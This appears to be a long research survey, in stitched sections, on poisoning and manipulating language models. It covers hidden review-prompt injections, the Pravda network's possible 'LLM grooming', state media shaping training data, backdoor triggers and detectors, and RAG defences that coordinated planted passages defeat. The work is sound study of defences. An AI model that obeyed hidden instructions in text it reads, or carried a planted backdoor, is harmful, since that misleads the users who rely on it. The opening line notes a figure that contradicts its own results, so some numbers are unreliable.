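The paper's text gives Gemini 3 Flash an overall rate of 70.9% for scores of 8 or more, but that can't be right if all three conference results are below 70%.

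Newer models aren't reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came out two months after GPT-5.4 but was far easier to influence, so the developer seems to matter more than the release date. Part of the gap in the last column comes from how strictly the models score papers. GPT-5.4 originally gave at least 88% of papers a score below 8, so many of them may have had further to rise. But its scores also rose much less often when increases of any size are counted, and some of the small increases may be variation between reviews.

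Most of the 12 models were smaller, cheaper ones, and none was among Google's or Anthropic's largest. The main test also used only one instruction. When Li, Xiong and colleagues varied the wording on Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest version almost completely controlled the outcome, while weaker ones had much less effect. GPT-5.4's low rates therefore show resistance to one simple instruction, and a stronger one might raise them.

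The contrast with ICML's 80% suggests that a hidden instruction's success depends on what it asks for. A model may be more likely to insert an odd phrase, which doesn't interfere with reviewing the paper, than to praise work it would otherwise criticise. The two studies may have used different models, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, an instruction to slant a report slightly, for instance by adding a company to a list of recommended suppliers, would be more likely to succeed than one to reverse the report's conclusion.

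A review tool's design also affects the result. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) added manipulative text to 50 rejected papers and gave them to four AI review systems. The text strongly influenced all four. Another model scored each written review out of 10, and the simplest system's average rose from 6.9 to 9.3. The average for the team's own system rose only from 7.3 to 8.0, but individual scores varied widely. That system detected the planted text in 8 of the 50 cases and usually treated it as a serious ethical violation.

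Teo and colleagues partly credit their system's use of an image of each page alongside the text, because the planted words don't appear in the image. A third system's average also rose by only 0.7 points. That system uses a second model to combine several reviews into one. This second model never receives the hidden instruction, but its own numerical scores still rose by 1.3 points.

The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) likewise reports that leading models are beginning to resist hidden instructions better in some settings. It also cites a study in which authors substantially raised AI review scores by rewording and repackaging a paper, without hiding anything. Resistance to hidden instructions wouldn't help there, because the model is responding to the visible text it is supposed to judge.

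Conference organisers have used the same trick, which has made hidden text harder to interpret. In 2026, NeurIPS also put hidden instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. In The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy*, the computer scientist Sören Auer says he found one after converting a PDF to Word, assumed the authors had put it there, and initially rejected their paper. He changed his mind when he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other reviewers discussing it online.

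## State propaganda and chatbot answers

The best-known claim that a government has corrupted chatbot answers concerns the Pravda network, the pro-Kremlin websites whose pages turned up in Common Crawl. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 as part of a larger group of sites it called Portal Kombat. At the time, the network had five sites, all aimed at Europeans. A year later it had 97, the American Sunlight Project reported in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). Some of the new sites targeted countries such as South Korea and Burkina Faso, and others targeted speakers of a particular language or an organisation such as NATO.

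### A network with few human readers

The sites publish nothing original. Software copies material from Russian state outlets such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates it, and posts it on many sites at once. In early 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, checked ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours and counted an average of 213 articles per site. From this it estimated that the whole network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year.

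That estimate is rough because one Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in the sample, and the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including one aimed at the United States that published 3,474 articles in two days. News reports such as Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) later presented the estimate as the network's actual output in 2024.

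Hardly anyone reads the sites. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search function, their pages often fail to scroll, and automatic translation turns BRICS, the group of countries, into "BRIKS".

The American Sunlight Project inferred that the network publishes mainly for software, including the crawlers that collect text for search engines and training datasets. It named the suspected tactic LLM grooming, which means publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models will absorb or retrieve it. It also considered two other possible motives, which could coexist: saturating the web so that people and other websites come across the material, and making a claim more believable by having people see it in several places. DFRLab's *Russia-linked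 Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's domains among the sources for Wikipedia articles, user-written notes on X and chatbot answers, which fits all three motives.

Part of the case for grooming rests on timing. The American Sunlight Project dates the network to February 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But elsewhere in the same document it gives early 2022, and UNITED24 Media gives April 2022. If the earlier dates are right, the network existed before ChatGPT. Its operators may have adopted a new aim later, but the founding date isn't evidence that they did. They also optimised the sites for search engines, as many website owners do. An operation that measured its success by the number of articles it published might also produce a huge output and show no interest in readers.

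There is some evidence that propagandists had the idea of influencing chatbots. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, telling Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". However, the article identifies the Pravda network's owner as Yevhen Shevchenko, a Crimean web developer. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network is meant to influence language models. That may well be right, but the evidence is circumstantial, and intent doesn't show that the attempt worked.

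### Two audits with very different results

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots did so 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, 33.5% of answers repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive. Seven of the ten chatbots directly cited Pravda articles, according to Nukta's *Russian disinformation infects AI*.

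Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) published much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They entered 13 questions into four chatbots through the ordinary web interfaces, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, and collected 416 answers. They coded by hand whether each answer confirmed the false claim and whether it cited a Pravda site.

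| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | Ten, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 |
| Claims tested | 15 false stories that the network had spread | Five from NewsGuard, three broad and widely debunked, five matching obscure details in Pravda articles |
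| Answers that supported the falsehood | 33% | 5% (21 answers) |
| Citations of Pravda sites | By seven chatbots | In 8% of answers (34), including 1% (4) that used them to support the falsehood |

The choice of chatbots probably explains only part of the gap. If the chatbots from the four companies in both audits had repeated false claims 5% of the time in NewsGuard's test too, the other six would have had to average about 52% for the overall rate to reach 33.5%.

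The wording of the questions may matter more. Alyukov and colleagues asked direct questions, such as whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, the social network owned by Donald Trump's media company. They say NewsGuard relied on obscure prompts designed to get past chatbots' safety filters. Such prompts are useful for testing whether a determined user can extract propaganda, but the resulting percentage doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would see it. The 5% figure doesn't estimate that either, because every question in both audits concerned a known falsehood.

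They also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard reported answers that debunked claims separately, so the complaint must be about how it classified individual answers. Outsiders can't check this because, according to Alyukov and colleagues, NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers.

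Alyukov and colleagues were fairly lenient in their own coding. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, shows that ten of the answers classed as debunking a claim presented Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports", which could leave a reader thinking the claim might be true. But adding those ten to the 21 supporting answers only raises the rate to 7.5%, so this difference in coding can't account for most of the gap.

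The date may also have mattered. By late April, corrections of some claims had appeared online in news coverage of NewsGuard's audit, and developers had had seven weeks to block the sites. Nobody has repeated NewsGuard's exact test on the later versions to see how much changed.

### Testing the data-void explanation

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cited the Pravda network because of data voids, which are topics that reliable outlets hadn't covered. They reason that successful grooming would lead chatbots to cite the network in answers to many kinds of question, whereas data voids would produce citations mainly on obscure claims.

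The citations did cluster. All 34 came from five questions, each of which a chatbot answered eight times:

| Claim in the question | Chatbot | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| A Ukrainian defence ministry official stole $46 million | Copilot | 8 of 8 |
| US laboratories are developing biological weapons in Armenia | Copilot | 8 of 8 |
| NATO has facilities and mercenaries in Odesa | Copilot | 8 of 8 |
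| The Pentagon supervises 13 such laboratories in Armenia | Copilot | 4 of 8 |
| Azov fighters burned an effigy of Trump | Grok-2 | 6 of 8 |

None of the three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced a Pravda citation. That fits the data-void explanation, but the evidence is weaker than 416 independent answers would provide. Copilot's eight answers to a question were often nearly the same, so they are closer to one observation than to eight. Even five questions picked at random from the 13 would miss all three broad ones about 20% of the time.

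A shortage of good sources can't fully explain why Copilot cited Pravda sites, because ChatGPT and Gemini received the same obscure questions and never cited one. Copilot's search system apparently returned sites that the other two chatbots didn't find or didn't use.

The answers that supported falsehoods are harder to explain. Gemini gave 14 of the study's 21 supporting answers, and these made up 13.5% of its own answers. It cited no Pravda pages, so citations can't show where those 14 came from. Gemini may have read pages it didn't cite, repeated something from its training data or guessed. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that guessing explains their results, because they saw no invented web addresses and several chatbots supported the same false claims, but they acknowledge they can't rule it out. Gemini was also the least consistent. Its repeated answers to the same question disagreed about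 whether the claim was true 17% of the time, compared with 3–4% for the other three chatbots.

A data void and a deliberate campaign can occur together. If nobody has built a NATO base in Odesa, reliable outlets have no reason to write about one until the false story spreads. Whoever invents the story creates the void and fills it at the same time, as Germain did with his hot-dog-eating contest. A campaign can also find a subject that news outlets already neglect and publish about it first.

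Alyukov and colleagues concede that someone could target data voids in this way but think it unlikely here. The Pravda network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and they would expect a campaign aimed at voids to concentrate on obscure stories. But a publisher producing millions of articles doesn't need to target voids. Most of its pages will rank below better sources, but a few will be the only match for someone's question. Successful grooming through search would therefore probably produce the same clustering. The data void explains why a chatbot retrieved the page, but someone may still have put the page there to groom chatbots. The study's subtitle attributes the citations to "information gaps, not manipulation", which goes further than its evidence.

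The researchers call their work preliminary. They tested a few claims on four chatbots, only in English. Brief extra tests suggested that versions of the same chatbot can behave differently.

They also warn that exaggerating the threat can do harm. Kremlin campaigns often overstate their own influence, partly to justify their budgets, so alarmed coverage can help them. One such operation flooded analysts with requests to debunk false stories. Earlier research has linked alarm about disinformation to lower trust in the media and more support for repressive policies. Attention to dramatic cases may also distract from more common uses of AI, such as writing phishing messages. These are reasons to report the size of the effect carefully, but they don't show that it is small.

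### Ordinary questions about the war

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on five aspects of the war in Ukraine, including peace talks and refugees. On each topic, the researchers asked a neutral question, a biased one and a "malicious" one that demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. They put all 15 questions to each chatbot in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, which gave 300 answers.

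Almost 18% of the answers cited at least one source linked to the Russian state, such as RT, Sputnik or a site tied to Russian intelligence. Only two links in the study led to the Pravda network. On broad subjects, already known state outlets appeared far more often than the anonymous network. This fits Alyukov and colleagues' finding that Pravda citations clustered on narrow claims.

The wording of the question affected how often chatbots cited Russian state sources, which appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. ChatGPT cited such sources nearly three times as often for malicious questions as for neutral ones, whereas Grok's rate barely changed. Differences this large support the view that prompt choice explains much of the gap between the two earlier audits.

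ISD counted the sources cited, but didn't test whether the answers were false. A chatbot might reasonably cite a Russian ministry when asked what Russia says. ISD's more worrying example is an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. ChatGPT listed it beside verified sources on alleged war crimes, so a reader could easily miss that it came from RT.

The language of the question made little difference to how often Russian state sources appeared. They appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the sources were in English whatever the language of the question, which may be why the results were similar.

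Maristany de las Casas says that researchers lack the data to judge whether LLM grooming is happening on a large scale.

### Language differences without web search

Language seems to matter more when a model answers from what it learned in training. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 with three versions of it that developers had fine-tuned for Ukrainian or Russian speakers. All four models are downloadable. They tested the models in Ukrainian, Russian and English on ten disputed wartime narratives, including the denial of atrocities at Bucha.

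When the questions were in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainians resisted Russian propaganda least, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. Kamińska and Klynina attribute the differences mainly to the training text, the languages it covered and the format of the questions. Nobody planted false documents for the experiment, so the results show that fine-tuning can change how a model handles propaganda in one language without any attack. Four related models are too few to establish a general rule about regional fine-tuning.

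### State-controlled text and what models learn

Waight and colleagues' study of state media provides the strongest evidence on training. They searched an open dataset and found about 41 documents that matched Chinese state text for every one from Chinese Wikipedia.

The team started with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. To find copies in the training data, they counted every sequence of five words in each document and calculated

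similarity(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / ( √(Σ aᵢ²) · √(Σ bᵢ²) )

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times sequence i appears in documents A and B. They counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two documents that each contain 100 different sequences would reach 0.2 by sharing 20 of them, which is unlikely unless one copied from the other or both copied from a third.

Waight and colleagues then tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model that had seen little Chinese, on three sets of Chinese documents, using one set for each version. They then gave each version ordinary fine-tuning in English and compared its answers to 144 prompts about China with the original model's. If the extra training had no effect, each version should give the more favourable answer about half the time.

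After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect, so the scripts themselves seem to matter. Random Chinese web pages also made the model somewhat more favourable, which means part of the shift came from Chinese text in general.

Training on scripted articles could reverse a model's answer. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and a version trained on 64,000 random web pages answered yes, but a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese, followed by Japanese, which shares some characters with Chinese.

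Slocum and colleagues needed a similar number of documents to implant a false claim. Both experiments concentrated the new text in a late round of training, so the same number of pages scattered through a full pretraining run would probably have less effect. Waight and colleagues say they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

The researchers therefore looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking identical political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers, all translated into one language, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that weren't about China. When another model judged the answers, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and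 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions that real users had asked gave similar results.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. For every country, the team put about 134 prompts to commercial models in the local language and in English. Where the press is less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, local-language answers were about as favourable as English ones, or slightly less so. The pattern was the same when the team used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language.

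This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ in other ways. Their citizens may censor themselves or sincerely support their government, and either would affect what they write online. Neither China nor Russia is among the 37, so the comparison doesn't directly test the countries at the centre of this debate. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits the results of all the studies. They repeat some of the studies on newer models on their companion site.

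These studies measure how favourable an answer is, not whether it is true. Other institutions may have a similar influence, as a smaller study by the same team found signs that public health agencies affect models' answers about national vaccine schedules. The concern with state media is that a model can repeat a government's wording without naming the source, so readers have no reason to suspect where it came from.

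### What is established for retrieval and for training

News reports often confused the data chatbots retrieve with the data they are trained on. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the Pravda network was infiltrating the data chatbots retrieve, but Meduza reported that the network's articles had entered the chatbots' training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* also described the audit as evidence about training.

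Retrieval is a much more likely explanation for NewsGuard's results than training. Most of the chatbots cited the network's pages, which they would normally find by searching. DFRLab found only 37 articles from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024, too few to explain much about the chatbots NewsGuard had tested by March 2025. Training could still have contributed, because developers may have collected more pages with their own crawlers or trained on the RT articles that the network copies.

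Chatbots with web search have cited Russian state sources, including the Pravda network, and have sometimes used them to support false claims. How often this happens to ordinary users is unknown, because the auditors chose the questions and AI companies publish little about what people ask. The audits also don't show how much the network changed the chatbots' answers. Measuring this would require comparing search results with and without the network's pages, as Zhang and colleagues did with planted Reddit comments.

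There is good evidence that state-controlled text gets into training datasets, that commercial models can reproduce some of it, and that enough of it can shift a small model's answers. The language differences make a similar effect in commercial models plausible. But no audit has shown a chatbot stating a particular falsehood because its developer trained it on Pravda pages. Researchers could look for this by switching off web search and asking successive versions of an open model, trained before and after the network's pages became common in the crawl, about the network's claims. They would also need to show that the newer model hadn't learned the claims from RT or from news articles debunking them.

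## Detecting and limiting corrupted inputs

Safeguards could stop a false page about ashwagandha from affecting a model's answers at any of four stages: when developers choose training data, when testers examine the finished model, when a search tool selects passages, or when the model determines which text to treat as instructions.

### Records, fixed copies and duplicates

A provenance record lists the source, collection date and filtering method of each part of a dataset. Goh and colleagues recommend such records for any model a hospital uses, and compare them to the rules that make drug manufacturers disclose where their ingredients come from. A developer who trains on clinical notes, for example, would record which systems the notes came from and which dates they cover. The hospital's security staff would check the record before anyone used the model.

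A record of where training data came from helps someone trace and remove a bad source later, but it doesn't show whether the source was truthful. For a crawl of billions of pages, the record may hold little more than an address and a date for each page.

Fixed snapshots with checksums ensure that everyone trains on the files the maintainer collected. This stops split-view poisoning, but the checksums also reject many harmless files. They don't help if the text was already false when the maintainer saved it. For example, a false Wikipedia edit timed just before the snapshot gets a valid checksum.

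*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team removed duplicates from the training data for a 30-billion-parameter model that the Latvian company Tilde built for 34 European languages. The team's software marks a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences have appeared before, and drops a document if more than half of its paragraphs are duplicates. The English data was too large for this process, so the team relied on whatever deduplication the data's original curators had done.

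The filter catches copied text but not translations. One Estonian medical document still appeared three times in the Estonian data, twice in a collection of translations, and again in other languages. The Pravda network translates the same articles for many sites, so they could also get past the filter.

The team also repeated text in smaller languages up to 2.5 times to make up for scarce data, which works against deduplication. A planted page in Latvian would therefore be used 2.35 times on average, compared with once for a page in Polish.

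### Who decides which sites to exclude

TildeOpen is also a rare documented case of a developer deliberately removing state propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues excluded domains on public and custom blacklists from the training data in every language. They say these included domains sanctioned under EU law, among them the Pravda network. They call this a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. That may be too strong, because the EU measures they cite ban broadcasting and distributing certain Russian outlets, and it isn't obvious that training a model counts as either.

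After applying the blacklists, the team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text, which fits Waight and colleagues' finding that state wording spreads well beyond official sites. So they used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics by the words they contained, and removed topics whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This cut about 5% of the Russian documents. They argue that because Russian law punishes opposition to the war with up to 15 years in prison, Russian-language text on the subject mostly reflects the state's view.

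A topic filter also removes writing by exiled journalists and critics of the war, as well as ordinary forum discussions. The team acknowledges that the filter may have removed social and cultural nuance. Training on less Russian text about the war may also leave the model with less information to counter any propaganda in later inputs. Nobody knows whether the filter helped, because the team didn't train a version without it or test the model for political bias. They warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda.

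The exclusions combined EU governments' sanctions on outlets, further domain restrictions by Latvia's media regulator, and the developers' own choices about which topics to drop. An outlet can challenge a sanction in court, as RT's French branch did unsuccessfully in 2022. There is no comparable way to challenge a developer's decision to drop a topic such as history. A government with enough influence over developers could use the same method to exclude its critics.

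Publishing the list lets outsiders check it for mistakes, but banned publishers can also use it to see when they need to register a new domain. The Pravda network adds sites quickly, so a list soon goes out of date. Blocking whole platforms at search time, which the Cornell Tech team tried with Reddit and similar sites, also removes honest pages along with planted ones.

### Looking for a backdoor without knowing its trigger

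A tester who knows the trigger can expose a reliable backdoor with a single prompt, but one who doesn't know it can't practically try every possibility. If the trigger is three ordinary words in a fixed order, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion (10,000³) combinations. At 1,000 prompts a second, testing them all would take about 32 years. A trigger can also be a tone or a subject, and no tester can list all of those. Even a tester who happens to use the right trigger still has to recognise the hidden behaviour when it appears.

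Researchers look for indirect signs of corruption. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that compares how fine-tuning changed a model's parameters with how it changed those of clean models. The original version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers rescaled the parameter changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test.

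Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A method that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none out of six. The models were also small, and the alarm threshold for one of them, Qwen, depended on a single clean model. The method looks at changes made by fine-tuning, so it would presumably miss a backdoor already present after pretraining. In the paper's tests, naming the trigger was also much harder than detecting that one exists.

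Another approach, which the Trigger-in-the-Haystack scanner relies on, is to let the model write freely in the hope that it recites some of the poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have triggered it. The test covered only free writing, not the complete scanner, and a trigger that is a fixed string might appear more often than one that is a tone of voice.

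Operators can also watch for backdoors while the model runs. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a common method for speeding up large models, in which a smaller "draft" model proposes the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The check looks for a rise in rejections, which happens when a trigger makes the large model behave oddly. It adds almost no overhead if the operator already uses a draft model. In the main tests, it missed at most 0.3% of triggered queries, but those tests used backdoors that nearly always worked when triggered. Most false alarms came from short answers. The check can also fail if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, which could happen if both models were trained on the same poisoned data.

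The accuracy of detectors that examine a model's internal activity can depend heavily on the kind of trigger. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), several methods ranked a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one over 94% of the time when the trigger was simple and the model had learned it well. When the trigger depended on the context, two standard methods did little better than chance. The paper's own method was nearly perfect on both kinds of trigger, though independent tests would be more convincing.

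Screening users' prompts takes fewer resources but catches less. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested four scanners on triggers for models that handle both text and images. One scanner caught 70% of triggers that used lookalike characters from other alphabets, but the scanners caught almost none of the triggers made of ordinary words.

None of these methods would find a planted claim that works without a trigger, so testers also need to check whether the model's claims are true, as Alber and colleagues did with their knowledge graph. Goh and colleagues suggest that tests of clinical reasoning would expose a poisoned model better than exam questions. They don't report trying this, but Tian and Rizoiu's guessing game gives the idea some support, because it revealed bad decisions that direct questions had missed. A test can reveal a planted claim only if it covers the subject of that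 claim.

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor even if the developer doesn't know the trigger, but the results varied widely in the experiments described earlier. A hospital that buys an open model and fine-tunes it for safety therefore can't assume that any backdoor is gone.

### Answering from each passage separately

An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the retrieved passages at once, so one false passage can affect how it interprets the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. An attacker can't change the result if

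n₁ − n₂ > k′

where k′ is the number of planted passages, and n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up among the passages that the attacker hasn't displaced.

Suppose a system retrieves ten passages on whether ashwagandha can harm the liver, and an attacker plants passages claiming that it can't. In the worst case, each planted passage displaces one that reported the risk.

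| Votes before the attack | Planted passages | Votes afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 yes, 3 no, 1 unclear | 1 | 5 yes, 4 no, 1 unclear | Yes still wins |
| 6 yes, 4 no | 1 | 5 yes, 5 no | Tie |
| 8 yes, 2 no | 3 | 5 yes, 5 no | Tie |

Each planted passage can move one vote from the leader to the runner-up, so the lead must be more than twice the number of planted passages to survive. With one planted passage, a lead of three votes survives, but a lead of two can become a tie.

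Answers in free text are harder to count because "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the separate answers, keeps the frequent ones and has the model write a final answer from those. For short answers, the default threshold is

μ = min(0.2n, 3)

where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. If all ten did, a keyword has to appear in two answers, so one planted passage can't introduce a new one. If only five did, one appearance is enough. The protection is therefore weaker on subjects that few pages cover, such as a new brand of capsules. Genuine keywords get through as well, so the planted one won't always win.

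Xiang and colleagues calculated that RobustRAG is guaranteed to answer 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions correctly, whatever a single planted passage among ten contains. Actual attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time, less often than the guarantee allows. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. On one model, the keyword version lowered the quality score for short biographies from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. It also struggles with questions that require combining facts from several passages. The guarantee no longer holds when five of the ten passages are corrupt.

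*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also uses the search engine's ranking. A model answers the question separately from each passage, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest group of passages whose answers don't conflict. If two groups are the same size, it chooses the one with higher-ranked passages. The main model then reads that group and writes the final answer.

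The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini given ten passages, one containing a hidden instruction. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted false claims.

| Method | News questions, no attack | Top passage corrupted | Tenth passage corrupted | Biographies, no attack | Tenth passage corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77% | 49% | 64% | 81.0 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% | 61.2 | 61.4 |
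| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 80.1 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG lost little quality when there was no attack, but it needs ten separate answers and 45 comparisons for each question. For larger sets of passages, it repeatedly draws small samples that favour high-ranked ones. Shen and colleagues report that this version still performed decently with up to 20 of 50 passages corrupted. However, they corrupted the lowest-ranked passages, and the bottom 20 account for less than 4% of the draws at the default settings. Corrupting only the top passage lowered one model's accuracy on news questions from 72% to 54%.

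Ranking is a useful signal when an attacker has to outrank established sites, but not when the planted page has no competition, as with Germain's hot-dog-eating contest, or when the attacker comments on a Reddit thread that already ranks well. The contradiction check can also miss attacks. Shen and colleagues argue that a targeted attack must disagree with the genuine pages, but an invented restaurant in a list of recommendations may not contradict anything.

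### When the planted passages agree

Voting relies on most passages being genuine. If an attacker plants several passages with the same claim, they can become the majority, and the defence will then discard the genuine passages as outliers. Shen and colleagues' main proof requires at least four-fifths of the passages to be genuine. Many tests use weaker attacks than a determined attacker would. The default test for *PRA-RAG* (2026), a later system that also combines results from small groups of passages, corrupts one passage out of eight (20%, rounded down).

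*Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested planted passages that supported one another and outnumbered the genuine ones in about 53% of cases. When ordinary RAG retrieved planted text, it gave the attacker's answer 57.6% of the time. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG lowered this only to 51.2%, and their accuracy without an attack was 21.6%. Another defence, SeCon-RAG, keeps the most coherent group of passages, which in this attack was the planted one.

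Some newer defences treat close agreement between passages as a warning sign. CoordGuard, proposed in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, compares passages' vectors to find coordinated ones. It lowered the attack success rate to about 17%. *GuardRAG* (2026) groups similar passages and removes suspicious groups, without extra calls to a language model. But *GuardRAG* acknowledges that the pattern may be too weak to detect when the system retrieves only a few planted passages, and that honest passages can also agree closely. For example, ten medical sites that repeat the same official warning about liver injury could look like a coordinated campaign.

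Adding more checks helps less if they share a weakness. If three checks each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 0.1% when their failures are independent, but 10% when they all miss the same attacks. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) combined several checks and cut the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1%. It worked less well against attacks designed with the defence in mind, because the same planted text could mislead both the step that reordered the passages and the one that looked for a consensus.

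A defence that lowers the attack success rate can also cause new errors that the rate doesn't show. Dahal and Xiong compared answers to the same questions with and without each defence. The defences blocked some attacks, but sometimes the system gave the attacker's answer only when a defence was in use. Which defence looked best also depended on how they defined a successful attack.

### Ranking instructions by their source

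Voting can reduce the effect of a hidden instruction, but it doesn't teach a model which text to obey. For *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a web page or other tool result. The training included examples of lower-ranked text that conflicted with higher-ranked instructions, and the model learned to ignore the lower-ranked text. This made it more resistant to several attacks, including some it hadn't trained on, but it also refused some harmless requests.

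Defences like this do much worse when attackers adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and against attempts to bypass safety rules. Two of the 12 train models to separate instructions from data. The team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

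Ranking instructions also depends on knowing who wrote them. In Lee and colleagues' medical test, the injected text was part of the patient's own message, so a model that ranked instructions correctly would still have treated it as the patient's. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found also put the injected text in the user's own message. Ranking doesn't help with a page that simply states that ashwagandha is harmless, because the page contains no instructions.

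Since some attacks will succeed, Goh and colleagues also recommend limiting what a misled model can do. For instance, a hospital's AI assistant could draft a change to a patient's medication, but a clinician would have to approve it before it reached the record. This protects against harmful actions as long as the clinician notices the error, but it doesn't help someone who reads a false answer at home.

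### Legal requirements and official guidance

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and attacks on pretrained components. It also covers inputs designed to make a model make mistakes, which could arguably include a planted web page. It doesn't specify a method or an acceptable error rate.

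These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) lists diagnosis, treatment recommendations and triage among the uses that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk. A general assistant that answers a shopper's question about a supplement probably falls outside that category. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including those that Bergmanis and colleagues cite on copyright and on describing training data. A description of the data could help outsiders find a bad source, but the duty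 to provide one doesn't oblige the developer to look for bad sources.

Patil and colleagues explain that in the United States, software that supports clinical decisions can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. They point out that this condition is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can fully inspect its reasoning, so oversight often depends on the hospital.

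Government guidance is more specific about methods but isn't binding. In May 2025, US security agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. It recommends tracking where data came from, checking files against cryptographic hashes and using digital signatures to verify changes. It also warns about the expired-domain and timed-edit attacks that Carlini and colleagues described.

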